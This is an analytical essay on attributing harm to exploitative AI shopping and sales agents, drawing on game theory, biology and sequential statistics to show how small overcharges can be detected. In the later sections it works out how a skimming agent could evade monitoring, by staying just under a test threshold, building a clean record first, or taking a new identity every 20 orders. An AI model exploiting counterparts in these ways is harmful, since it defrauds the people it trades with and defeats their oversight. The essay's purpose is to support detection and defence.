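# Attributing harm to exploitative AI agents when exploitation is subtle or hidden by chance

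## What must an agent know before it can avoid an exploiter?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision. Most run on the large language models behind chatbots. In commerce, they search for goods, negotiate prices and pay for purchases. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterpart is the agent on the other side of a dealing, or the party behind that agent. A counterpart exploits the other side when it gains at their expense by taking unfair advantage of their ignorance, weakness or dependence, though people disagree about what counts as unfair. Attributing harm to a counterpart means establishing that a loss occurred, that this counterpart caused it, and that the cause was exploitation rather than chance, error or fair dealing.

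Trade of this kind is still small. Large retailers spent 2026 adapting their sites to AI agents, and in November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets an agent pay by card within limits the customer sets. Shoppers are more hesitant than retailers. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. AI assistants still brought retailers less than 1% of their web traffic.

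When buyer and seller both delegate to AI agents, a person might never look at a particular deal. Many deals also involve too little money to justify a lawsuit. The harmed side's remaining option is to take its business elsewhere.

### Partner choice

Partner choice means rewarding good counterparts and punishing bad ones by choosing whom to deal with. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, give the example of buying a basket of cherries from a farmer. Both gain from the sale, but the buyer will tend to refuse it if a better deal is available elsewhere. A buyer who gets home and finds bruised fruit hidden at the bottom of the basket can likewise go to another stall next week.

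Biologists have studied the mechanism closely in cleaner wrasse, small coral-reef fish of the genus *Labroides*. The wrasse eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the mucus that protects the client's skin. A bite of mucus makes the client jolt. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026), visiting clients with access to several cleaning stations then typically swim off, and may go to a different cleaner next time. Resident clients with only one station in reach chase the cleaner instead. Hammerstein and Noë report that residents also get worse service than clients that can switch.

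*Principles of cooperation across systems* describes a rule called Walk Away: "stay if things are good, otherwise leave". To follow it, an agent needs to know only how well it is doing. But in a market, an agent that leaves after every bad result will drop honest suppliers who had a bad week, and if the problem is in its own software or the marketplace, it will have the same problem with the next supplier.

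More discriminating partner choice needs partners who can judge one another. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) argue in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* that honesty evolved in people because others were watching for signs of who would make a good partner. They cite the Martu, among whom the hunters who shared most, rather than the most skilled, were chosen most often for joint hunts. They also cite experiments in which people with an incentive to cheat tended to do so, but only by small margins, which victims are least likely to notice.

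A model by Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, shows how much depends on being seen. Two partners trade favours, each gaining *b* − *c* per round, and the partnership survives each round with probability *w*. One of them can pay a cost *a* to raise the other's chance of surviving the round by Δ*w*. If the other is lost anyway, a third party is available as a replacement with probability *f*. Help that nobody sees pays only if

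(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* / (1 − *w*) × (*b* − *c*) > *a*.

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.3 and *a* = 1, and no replacement is available, unseen help benefits the helper if it raises the partner's chance of survival by more than 35 percentage points. With the same values but *f* at one half, even help that makes survival certain leaves the helper neither better nor worse off. Help that others see usually becomes more worthwhile as replacements become easier to find, because onlookers are possible future partners. Barclay's model concerns rescuing a partner, not charging it honestly, so it applies to trade only by analogy. Still, the analogy is worrying for anyone relying on partner choice to keep AI agents honest in matters their counterparts cannot observe.

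### Four things to establish

Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders coffee beans every week from a roaster's sales agent. This week it expected to pay about $100, but the bill is $108.

Whether the café has lost anything depends on the benchmark, which is the price or outcome that a fair dealing would have produced. If the benchmark is $100, the loss is $8. If the market price of beans rose by 8% during the week, there is no loss. The café could estimate the benchmark from last week's bill or other sellers' advertised prices, but both can mislead. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which six sellers advertised about $70 a day, although each rented day cost them $80. The sellers recovered the difference through two charges deep in a twenty-clause contract: up to $15 for refuelling and up to $12 for a pre-ticked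 add-on. Because all six priced this way, a renter who compares advertised rates would not see that the full bill can come to about $97. Losses also go unnoticed when no one hides a fee. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among employees, people with weaker agents did not notice that they got worse deals.

An agent that has confirmed a loss must still find its cause. The café's $108 may include a delivery surcharge and a marketplace commission, and the café's own agent may have ordered the wrong grade of bean. Some organisms, such as yucca plants, don't have this problem. Yucca moths pollinate the plant's flowers and lay eggs in them, and the plant aborts the flowers that hold too many eggs. Because the eggs are in the aborted flowers, the plant punishes the right moth's offspring without needing any information about the moth. Agents that trade through chains of other agents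 can seldom link harm to its source so directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists responsibility and legal liability for "harms not caused by any single AI system" among the field's unsolved problems.

Even if the roaster did raise the price, it may have had an innocent reason, such as higher costs, software that misread the order, or fair bargaining. Outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the counterpart's behavior, and this variation is called noise. Wahba reports that when Visa told 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television would work for gaming. If a buyer's own agent goes wrong that often, one unsuitable purchase is weak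 evidence against a seller, and the buyer needs repeated dealings to conclude more.

Finally, the café's agent must be able to recognise the roaster's agent next time. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* keeps a fixed territory, so after a bite the client knows which place to avoid. Its relative *Labroides bicolor* roves over large areas. Pessina and colleagues point out that a client may be unable to find the same roving cleaner again, or may run into the one it is trying to avoid. A software agent is harder to keep track of than either fish, since its operator can give it a new name and storefront at almost no cost. Payment systems do not solve this, because a payment can clear whether or not the agent has behaved well in the past. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the ability to pay under one technical standard for agents, x402. It lists whether an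 agent is who it claims to be and has behaved well under another, ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain.

### Four forms of harm

Hard bargaining pushes a price as far as the other side's skill, patience or alternatives allow. The victim knows what it paid but may be unable to show that the bargaining was unfair rather than just tough.

Selective disclosure means saying only true things while omitting, or never asking about, facts that would change the other side's decision. A sales agent might truthfully praise a van's new tyres without mentioning its failing gearbox, and when the gearbox breaks, the buyer blames bad luck.

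Sellers add hidden fees through terms the buyer did not read or a box it did not untick. Unneeded services are harder to catch because many are credence goods, meaning the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether they were necessary or fairly charged.

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over victims or causes that no single case stands out. An agent that adds two cents to each of a million bills takes $20,000, but no customer loses enough to be likely to complain.

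| Form of harm | Step at which it usually escapes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Showing that it was exploitation | The price is plain, but no agreed line separates tough from unfair |
| Selective disclosure | Showing a loss; once the missing fact comes out, showing that it was exploitation | Every statement was true, so the result looks like bad luck or poor judgement |
| Hidden fees and unneeded services | Showing a loss | The buyer overlooks the charge or has no benchmark for it |
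| Diffuse harm | Showing a loss, if many victims share it; showing the cause, if many agents contribute | Each loss, or each agent's part in it, is too small to stand out |

Recognition is not in the table because all four can evade it. Even after an exploiter has been found responsible for harm, it can return under another name.

### When leaving pays

Certainty is not necessary for a sensible decision to leave. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that the counterpart exploits. Let *L* be the total that the agent would lose by staying if it does, and *C* the cost of switching, which includes finding and vetting a replacement. Leaving pays if

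*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the café expects to place 50 more orders, an exploitative roaster would overcharge by $8 on each, and switching would cost $100. Then *L* is $400, and the café should switch if it thinks the probability of exploitation is above 25%. At 10%, the expected loss from staying is $40, which is less than the cost of switching, so the café does better to stay.

This assumes the new roaster is honest. If the new roaster would overcharge in the same way with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. With *q* at 20%, the café needs to be more than 45% sure that its current roaster is cheating before it switches. With *q* above 75%, it should stay even if it knows its current roaster is cheating, because switching would cost $100 and probably lead to another cheater.

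The condition also shows how much an exploiter can get away with. If the replacement is again honest and the café is certain it is being overcharged, it will still tolerate up to $2 extra an order, since switching costs 50 × $2 = $100. If its suspicion never rises above 25%, it will tolerate up to $8. The café's doubt lets the roaster overcharge four times as much, although a larger overcharge also leaves clearer evidence and so risks raising the café's suspicion.

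Cleaner fish seem to operate within such a margin. In the model by Pessina and colleagues, a client gains less from each further moment of cleaning as its parasites disappear, and it leaves when that gain no longer outweighs the harm from bites. A cleaner can therefore bite more at the start of an inspection than towards the end without driving the client away. Field observations and laboratory tests on both species of wrasse fitted the prediction that cleaners grow more cooperative as the inspection goes on.

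AI agents do not reliably follow the condition. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates markets where customers depend on better-informed experts, some AI customers kept approaching experts even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. Better attribution will not help an agent that already has the evidence but does not act on it.

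### How switching can help a cheat

Free movement also benefits the exploiter, who can leave before the victim reacts. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators then gain 2 points each per round, while a defector facing a cooperator gains 3. A player who defects, leaves and finds another trusting partner can gain 3 every round, more than any loyal cooperator. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) explain in *Repeated games with partner choice* that this is why no population in which everyone cooperates from the first round is stable once players can leave. New partners have to begin with a period without cooperation, long enough to make defecting and leaving unprofitable, and honest pairs lose the gains they could have made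 in that time.

Even so, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% in the simulations, though the exact figure depends on the range of payoffs tested. Cooperators stayed together, so the pool of players looking for a partner filled up with cheats, who then mostly met each other. That protection is weakest when cheats are rare, because a victim that leaves releases the cheat into a pool of mostly trusting strangers. A victim that stays and stops cooperating keeps the cheat from moving on to them.

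Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, mention two remedies from earlier models: detecting cheats more effectively and making switching costly. A charge that doubled the café's switching cost to $200 would slow down a roaming cheat, but it would also raise how strongly the café should suspect its roaster of exploitation before leaving, from 25% to 50%. Better detection doesn't have this drawback, but the encouraging result from Graser and colleagues already assumes it. Their players know after every round whether the partner cooperated or defected, and no one ever defects by mistake, whereas the café's agent has only a bill for $108 to judge by.

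## How many dealings does it take to tell exploitation from bad luck?

The café's $108 bill is weak evidence on its own. Suppose an honest roaster's bills average $100 but vary from week to week with bean prices, delivery costs and small errors in weighing. The standard deviation, σ, measures this variation. If σ is $8 and the bills follow a bell curve, an honest roaster will charge $108 or more about one week in six.

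Many bills together are better evidence than one. The café can subtract the $100 benchmark from each bill and average the differences. Chance highs and lows partly cancel, so over *n* dealings the standard deviation of the average shrinks to σ/√*n*. After 64 dealings it is $8/8, or $1. A skim, meaning a small overcharge of δ dollars on every bill, does not cancel, so with enough dealings the café can distinguish it from chance.

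### The sample-size formula

The café needs to set a threshold and flag the roaster as an exploiter if the average difference exceeds it. Wherever the threshold is, the café can make two mistakes. It may flag an honest roaster, and the share of honest sellers that a test wrongly flags is its false accusation rate, α. Or it may miss a real exploiter, which happens with probability β. The test's power is the probability that it flags a real exploiter, 1 − β.

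An honest roaster's average difference falls somewhere around zero. To keep α at 5%, the line must lie 1.645 standard deviations of the average above zero, since a bell curve has 5% of its area beyond that point. This number is z_α. A skimming roaster's average falls somewhere around δ. For the test to catch it 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the line, and this number is z_β. Adding the two distances gives

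δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√*n*,

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ².

Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean*, uses the same formula, and *Statistical primer* lists both *z*-values. The test is one-sided because the café only wants to know whether it is paying too much.

With σ at $8, the top of the fraction is about 396. To detect a $2.50 skim, the café divides this by 2.50², which gives about 64 dealings. It should flag the roaster if those bills average more than about $101.65. For a $0.50 skim, it needs about 1,584 dealings. At one order a week, that takes 15 months for the larger skim and 30 years for the smaller.

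By then the café has lost about $160 to the larger skim and $792 to the smaller. The loss before detection is *n* × δ, and because *n* grows as 1/δ², the loss grows as 1/δ. A skim one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many dealings to detect, so the exploiter collects five times as much. Collecting it also takes 25 times as long, unless the exploiter has many customers.

The same square law appears when agents depart from expected behaviour in ways other than price. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a simple soccer game on a grid. They mixed an attacker's normal strategy with a timid one and measured how long a statistical test took to detect the change. As the share ε of timid play shrank, detection time grew as 1/ε².

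The formula also gives the smallest skim that a buyer can expect to catch. Over the 50 more orders the café plans, the test has 80% power only against skims of $2.81 or more. Against a $0.50 skim its power is 11%, not much higher than its 5% chance of flagging an honest roaster.

Buyers can shorten the wait by sharing records. If 400 cafés use the same roaster and each loses $0.50 an order, they reach 1,584 dealings after about four orders each, which takes a month instead of 30 years. Together they have still lost $792, but only about $2 per café. A single café with four bills has a 6% chance of flagging the roaster. The calculation assumes that the roaster skims from all 400 and that random variation in one café's bills is unrelated to another's.

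### Base rates

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers, of which 20 skim $2.50 per dealing. After 64 dealings with each seller, a test with 80% power flags 16 of the 20 exploiters. With a false accusation rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 honest sellers. Only about 25% of the 65 flagged sellers are exploiters, so a buyer that drops every flagged seller loses about three honest sellers for each exploiter it removes.

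A flag raises the probability that the buyer is being exploited from 2% to about 25%, which is often too low to act on. If exploitation would cost a café $2.50 on each of 50 further orders, or $125 in total, and switching costs $100, the café should be at least 80% sure it is being exploited before it leaves.

A stricter line protects honest sellers, but either more exploiters escape or the test needs more dealings:

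| False accusation rate | Exploiters flagged after 64 dealings (of 20) | Honest sellers flagged (of 980) | Dealings needed to keep 80% power | Loss to a $2.50 skim by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 64 | $160 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 103 | $258 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 159 | $398 |

At the strictest setting, almost every flag is correct, but 14 of the 20 exploiters go undetected unless buyers continue for another 95 dealings. Detecting a $0.50 skim at that setting would take nearly 4,000 dealings.

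Buyers need fewer extra dealings if they retest only the flagged sellers. If they run the 5% test again on 64 new dealings with each of the 65 flagged sellers, they will flag about 13 of the 16 exploiters and only two or three of the 49 honest sellers. But seven exploiters now escape instead of four, and the flagged exploiters keep skimming during the second test.

A marketplace can also choose to limit the share of its flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. This is more lenient than trying to avoid even one false accusation among 1,000 sellers. Gauthier and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulated game with two weak deviations. In all 300 runs, the false discovery rate rule produced a flag at least as early as the stricter rule.

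### Testing as the bills arrive

The sample-size formula fixes the number of dealings in advance, but the café gets one bill a week and would like to leave as soon as the evidence is good enough. It can't run the 5% test after every bill and act on the first positive result, because each check is another chance to flag an honest roaster by luck. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) simulated this problem in comparisons of forecasts and found that tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had actual error rates of up to 15% when the user could choose when to stop. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) attributes much of scientists' recent trouble reproducing published results to this kind of repeated checking.

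Continuous monitoring can make the errors much worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined changes in the standards of AI models that grade other models' work. A common test, applied repeatedly to recent results, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms in 3%, and it caught 97% of the real changes on the first dataset and between 83% and 100% on the second.

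The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for such situations in the 1940s, for quality control in factories. After each bill, the café asks how much more likely that bill would be from a skimming roaster than from an honest one. If *x* is the bill minus the benchmark, this likelihood ratio is

exp[(δ/σ²) × (*x* − δ/2)].

For a $2.50 skim and σ of $8, a bill of $108 has a ratio of 1.30, meaning a skimming roaster is 30% more likely than an honest one to send it. The ratio is 0.95 for a bill of $100 and 0.70 for a bill of $92. The café multiplies the ratios together as the bills come in. With a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power, it flags the roaster when the product reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, clears it when the product falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, and otherwise waits for another bill. On average it decides after roughly 40 dealings if the roaster is skimming and 30 if it is honest, compared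 with 64 for the fixed test. If the bills are mixed, the decision can take much longer.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies Wald's method retrospectively to the elderly patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many people in his care. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential tests on complaints.

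Newer tests let the café stop whenever it likes without raising the false accusation rate above the chosen limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis that the seller is honest. The bettor starts with $1, and each bill multiplies the bettor's money by that bill's likelihood ratio. If the roaster is honest, the game is fair, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at $1. If a bettor who quits on reaching $20 got there more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would be above 5% × $20 = $1, which contradicts this. So the café can flag the roaster whenever the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 20, and it will wrongly flag at most 5% of honest roasters however long it keeps checking. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this is Wald's test without the lower limit at which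 a seller is cleared.

Being able to stop at any time makes this test somewhat less powerful. By the 64th dealing, it has flagged a $2.50 skimmer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test. But it can continue past that point, and it will eventually flag every roaster that keeps skimming that amount.

The café also has to guess the size of the skim. In the formula above, a bill counts against the roaster only if *x* is more than δ/2. If the café tests for a $2.50 skim and the roaster skims less than $1.25, the evidence against the roaster therefore falls, on average, with each bill. Gauthier and colleagues deal with this by averaging many tests, each tuned to a different size of deviation. In a simulated chase between predators and prey, the averaged test worked without the size of the deviation being specified, and its detection time still grew as 1/ε².

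### What more data cannot repair

All these calculations treat the $100 benchmark as exact. Suppose the fair price has risen to $100.50 without the café knowing. An honest roaster that charges the new price then looks the same as one that skims $0.50. The café will wrongly flag it 13% of the time after 64 dealings and 80% of the time after 1,584. More data makes this mistake more likely because the café measures the gap from the wrong benchmark more precisely.

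Similarly, statistical monitoring for the public inquiry into Shipman's murders singled out five family doctors in West Sussex for their high death rates. Billett, Kendall and Old, in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, reviewed mortality data, patient registrations and the case notes of patients who had died. Kendall, Old and Billett (2004), in *Investigation into GPs with high patient mortality*, attributed the excess to a "nursing home effect". A doctor with many nursing-home patients will see more deaths than average however good the care is, and more years of data would only have made such a doctor look more suspicious.

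The café could estimate the benchmark by buying the same beans from a second roaster that it trusts. Both averages are then noisy, which is why the two-group formula in *Statistical primer* has an extra factor of 2. With the error rates used so far, detecting a $2.50 skim would take about 127 dealings with each roaster. If the café has only 64 bills from the trusted one, its benchmark has a standard deviation of $1, and it cannot reach 80% power to detect a skim below about $2.49, however many dealings it has with the suspect. The comparison also cannot reveal the skim if the second roaster skims the same amount, as the sellers did in Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market.

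Another possible benchmark is the seller's own past behavior. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, cite the biological passport used in professional sport, which tracks an athlete's blood and other markers over time and tests whether changes fit natural variation. For the roaster, this method could reveal a skim that began last month but would miss one that began with the first order. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fixed baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or drift after deployment. Even the tests by Gauthier and colleagues require someone to know either how an honest agent would behave or what each alternative action would have paid, and a buyer in a real negotiation may know neither.

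Noise that dealings have in common is a different problem. A poor harvest or a faulty software update can push many bills up together, and then they don't cancel in the average. If every pair of bills has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*],

which never falls below σ√ρ. With ρ at 0.1, 64 bills contain about as much information as nine independent ones. A café that overlooks the correlation and keeps its line at $101.65 will flag an honest roaster 27% of the time instead of 5%. Pooling is even more vulnerable because it relies on large numbers. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 400 cafés' 1,584 bills are worth about 94 independent ones, which leaves them little chance of finding a $0.50 skim. They could remove some of the shared noise by comparing their roaster with others in the same week, if they can find others that are honest.

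An exploiter may also adapt to the test by building up a good record first. Gauthier et al. and Capitaine et al. derive detection times for agents that deviate in the same way throughout, so their results don't cover this case. In the betting test, an honest roaster drives the product down, on average, as fast as a $2.50 skimmer drives it up. A roaster that behaves honestly for 200 dealings and then starts skimming $2.50 therefore gains, on average, about 200 extra dealings before the café flags it.

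A method often used to monitor surgeons' results avoids this weakness. *Debate* describes the CUSUM chart, which adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so past success cannot hide a later decline. Imperial College has applied such charts to deaths in English hospitals since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care. The chart will eventually flag an honest seller too, so an alert is better grounds for investigating a seller than for concluding that it exploited anyone.

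Capitaine and colleagues propose testing in separate batches and ignoring everything before the current one. This copes with exploiters that change their behaviour, but it no longer limits the overall chance of a false accusation. If the café applies a fresh 5% test to every 64 bills, an honest roaster has a better than even chance of failing at least one of the first 14 tests. An exploiter that knows the threshold can also stay just under it. A roaster that sees the same bills as the café could keep a running total of the differences and skim only as much as keeps that total below the threshold. It could skim about $105 per batch on average, or $1.65 a dealing, with no more risk of being flagged than an honest roaster.

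Changing names takes less skill. Suppose the roaster skims $2.50 an order and gives its sales agent a new identity every 20 orders. The café's product goes back to 1 with each new identity and has only about a one in ten chance of reaching 20 before the next change. The roaster takes $50 under each name, and the café can't tell that the bills come from the same agent.

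## What happens to cooperation when blame is often wrong?

Both kinds of test error weaken partner choice. A supplier that exploits the café and is excused keeps both the customer and the money. If the café instead punishes a supplier that was only unlucky, it loses a good supplier and gives every supplier less reason to be honest.

Let *G* be what the roaster can gain by skimming before the café next decides whether to stay, and *V* what it would lose if the café left. A roaster that skims loses the café with probability 1 − β, the test's power. An honest one still loses it with probability α, the false accusation rate. Honesty pays if

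(1 − β − α) × *V* > *G*.

With power at 80%, α at 5% and *V* at $400, the café deters any skimming that would earn the roaster less than $300. If α rises to 30% with power unchanged, the limit falls to $200. A one-percentage-point rise in the rate of false accusations weakens the incentive to charge fairly as much as the same rise in the rate of missed exploiters. The incentive disappears if the café drops honest and dishonest roasters equally often.

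### Why the innocent must sometimes pay

Forgiving every roaster that might just be unlucky doesn't work either. Green and Porter (1984) showed why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, a model of a cartel whose firms agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price can fall because a member secretly sells more or because demand is weak. In equilibrium, the firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set trigger, and they return to the agreement after a fixed time. This threat stops anyone from cheating, but weak demand still sets off price wars, even though every firm knows that the others are innocent. The firms have to carry out the threat anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they let low prices pass.

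The café can use the same strategy. Suppose the roaster earns $10 on each honest weekly order and could skim another $8. Bills vary with a standard deviation of $8, as before, and the café stops ordering for a few weeks after any bill above about $113. An honest roaster sends such a bill 5% of the time, and a skimming one 26% of the time. If the pause lasts four weeks, a skimming roaster averages about $8.80 a week and an honest one $8.30, so skimming still pays more. With a five-week pause, the skimming roaster averages about $7.80 and the honest one $8. But the honest roaster then fills only 20 orders, on average, before each five-week pause, so it loses a fifth of its trade with the café even though it never skims.

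Smaller skims change the bills less, so deterring them makes an honest roaster lose more trade. Deterring a $2.50 skim requires a nine-week pause, which cuts an honest roaster's trade by 31%.

### Longer reviews and forgiveness

Much of this waste comes from judging each bill separately. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) studies an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. The employer uses a review strategy, adding up the results over a long period and punishing the worker, for a limited time, only if the total falls too far below what steady effort would usually produce. Then a new review begins. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out within a review, so a diligent worker seldom fails. If both sides are patient enough, long reviews bring them close to what they could achieve if the employer could also see the worker's effort.

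The café could use the 64-bill test as its review, with a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power against a $2.50 skim. A 22-week pause after each failed review is enough to deter that skim, and an honest roaster loses less than 2% of its trade instead of 31%. However, a roaster that skims anyway can do so for more than a year before the first verdict. A roaster can also skim just below the threshold, and making reviews four times as long only halves the amount it can take per dealing.

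Another way to reduce waste is to forgive some apparent offences. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move, so one accidental defection between two such players starts a chain of retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the chain by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that generous tit-for-tat has to forgive enough to correct errors, but not so much that players who always defect can exploit it.

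In the café example, a ten-week pause after every high bill leaves an honest roaster with only two-thirds of the possible orders. If the café forgives half of the high bills, chosen at random, the honest roaster gets 80%, but a roaster that always skims $8 averages about $7.80 a week instead of $5. If the café forgives more than about 53% of high bills, skimming pays better than honesty.

Early language models struggled to find this balance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. With a basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round against each other without flips and 2.07 with them,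 while GPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62. The flips alone would have lowered the average by about 0.1 points for two players who always meant to cooperate, so most of the loss came from retaliation.

Willis and colleagues also let successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones in populations of 12, starting from equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players. With Claude's basic strategies, aggression took over in 4% of runs without noise and 15% with it. When Claude had first criticised and rewritten its strategies, the figures were 16% and 37%. They argue that this is because noise can mask aggression. A player that breaks a run of cooperation must have meant to if the game has no errors, but otherwise it could have been an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate. But when GPT-4o's basic strategies started from a mostly aggressive population, noise made aggression slightly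 less likely to win.

### How one disagreement spreads

So far the café has relied on its own dealings, but a buyer that has never met a seller needs to know how that seller treated others. Biologists and game theorists call cooperation based on such information indirect reciprocity. An agent helps others because a good reputation brings it help from third parties. In the standard model, a donor can give up a payoff *c* to give a recipient a larger payoff *b*, and onlookers then judge the donor good or bad.

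Onlookers face a difficulty here. Partner choice requires agents to turn away exploiters, but a refusal to deal with an exploiter can look just like a refusal to deal with anyone else. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, compare four judging rules. All four approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing one. They differ when the recipient is bad:

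| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Some rules also consider the donor's own reputation. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, count 4,096 combinations of a judging rule with a rule for whom to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa had earlier found that eight of these combinations keep cooperation stable. These are now called the "leading eight", and they include simple standing and stern judging. The result assumes that reputations are public, so everyone always agrees about who is good.

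*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. In its model, each player keeps its own list of who is good, sees most but not all interactions, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or refusal for help. A single mistake can then spread even though everyone follows the same rule. For example, everyone may think well of everyone else until Ann mistakes Ben's help for a refusal. Ann now thinks Ben is bad, so she turns him down when he next needs help, which is justified given what she believes. The others still think Ben is good, so those who see her refuse him judge her bad. One of them, Carl, later refuses to help Ann. Dora, who missed Ann's refusal and still thinks well of her, then judges Carl bad.

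Hilbe and colleagues simulated 90 players. A third used one of the "leading eight" reputation rules, a third always helped, and a third never did. Players misread 5% of what they saw. After two million interactions, players using stern judging rated others no better than at random, and those using a related rule rated everyone as bad. Four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, gave a good reputation to between 31% and 50% of the players who never helped. Under these four rules, refusing to help a bad recipient counts as good, so players who never helped could earn good reputations by refusing each other.

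The rules did little better when players could copy whichever strategy earned the most. When *b* was five times *c*, four of the eight rules survived less than 1% of the time. Only one rule, consistent standing, clearly beat both the players who always helped and those who never did. It made up 89% of the population on average, but even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

Lee and colleagues argue that strict rules are fragile because of how they treat anyone who helps a badly rated player. They use graded reputations and ask whether a small doubt about someone fades or grows. For the leading eight rules, the answer depends on how much a donor's standing falls when onlookers think slightly worse of the recipient it helped. Under stern judging, the donor's standing falls as much as the recipient's, so doubts grow. It does not fall at all under simple standing, which puts that rule on the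 borderline between recovery and decline.

A more general result comes from Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. They show that cooperation depends on how far opinions agree, measured by the chance that one player thinks well of someone given that another player does. If opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable. A player that helps others a share *p* of the time then earns

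(*b* × *P*_b − *c*) × *p* + *b* × *P*_0,

where *P*_b is how much more help it gets back for helping more, and *P*_0 is the help it would get anyway. Because this is a straight line in *p*, the player does best either by always helping or by never helping. It gains nothing by choosing whom to help, since its own opinion of a recipient gives it no information about what onlookers think of that recipient. In a market like this, a buyer that turned away an exploiter would get no credit for it. The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of several might still hold together.

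### Forgiving together, judging together

Forgiveness helps two partners who deal only with each other, and Schmid and colleagues tested whether it also helps the leading eight. In a mixed population with 5% errors, players using one of the rules thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate, because disagreements had spread. When they also forgave 5% of the acts they would normally condemn, that figure rose to 12.5%, and the share of constant defectors they rated as good rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. A player that forgives a defector disagrees with those who don't, and the disagreement spreads just as an error would. Forgiving in action, by sometimes helping players with bad reputations, did slightly better, cutting the bad opinions to 10.9%, but it never led to full cooperation.

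*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* offers another proposal, which replaces good-or-bad judgments with finer scores so that one misjudgment need not ruin a reputation.

The most direct remedy is to make players agree about each other's reputations. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* suggests doing this through gossip or institutions that broadcast reputations. In one model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, players adopt each other's opinions of third parties, and the longer they gossip, the closer each player comes to having a single public reputation. Theorists also understand public reputations best. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which rules remain evolutionarily stable despite errors, but only for public reputations.

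However, a verdict can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. If 400 cafés each judge an honest roaster separately with a 5% false accusation rate, about 20 of them will drop it. If they all rely on one shared test with the same rate, the roaster has a 5% chance of losing all 400. The expected loss is 20 cafés either way, but few small sellers could survive losing all 400.

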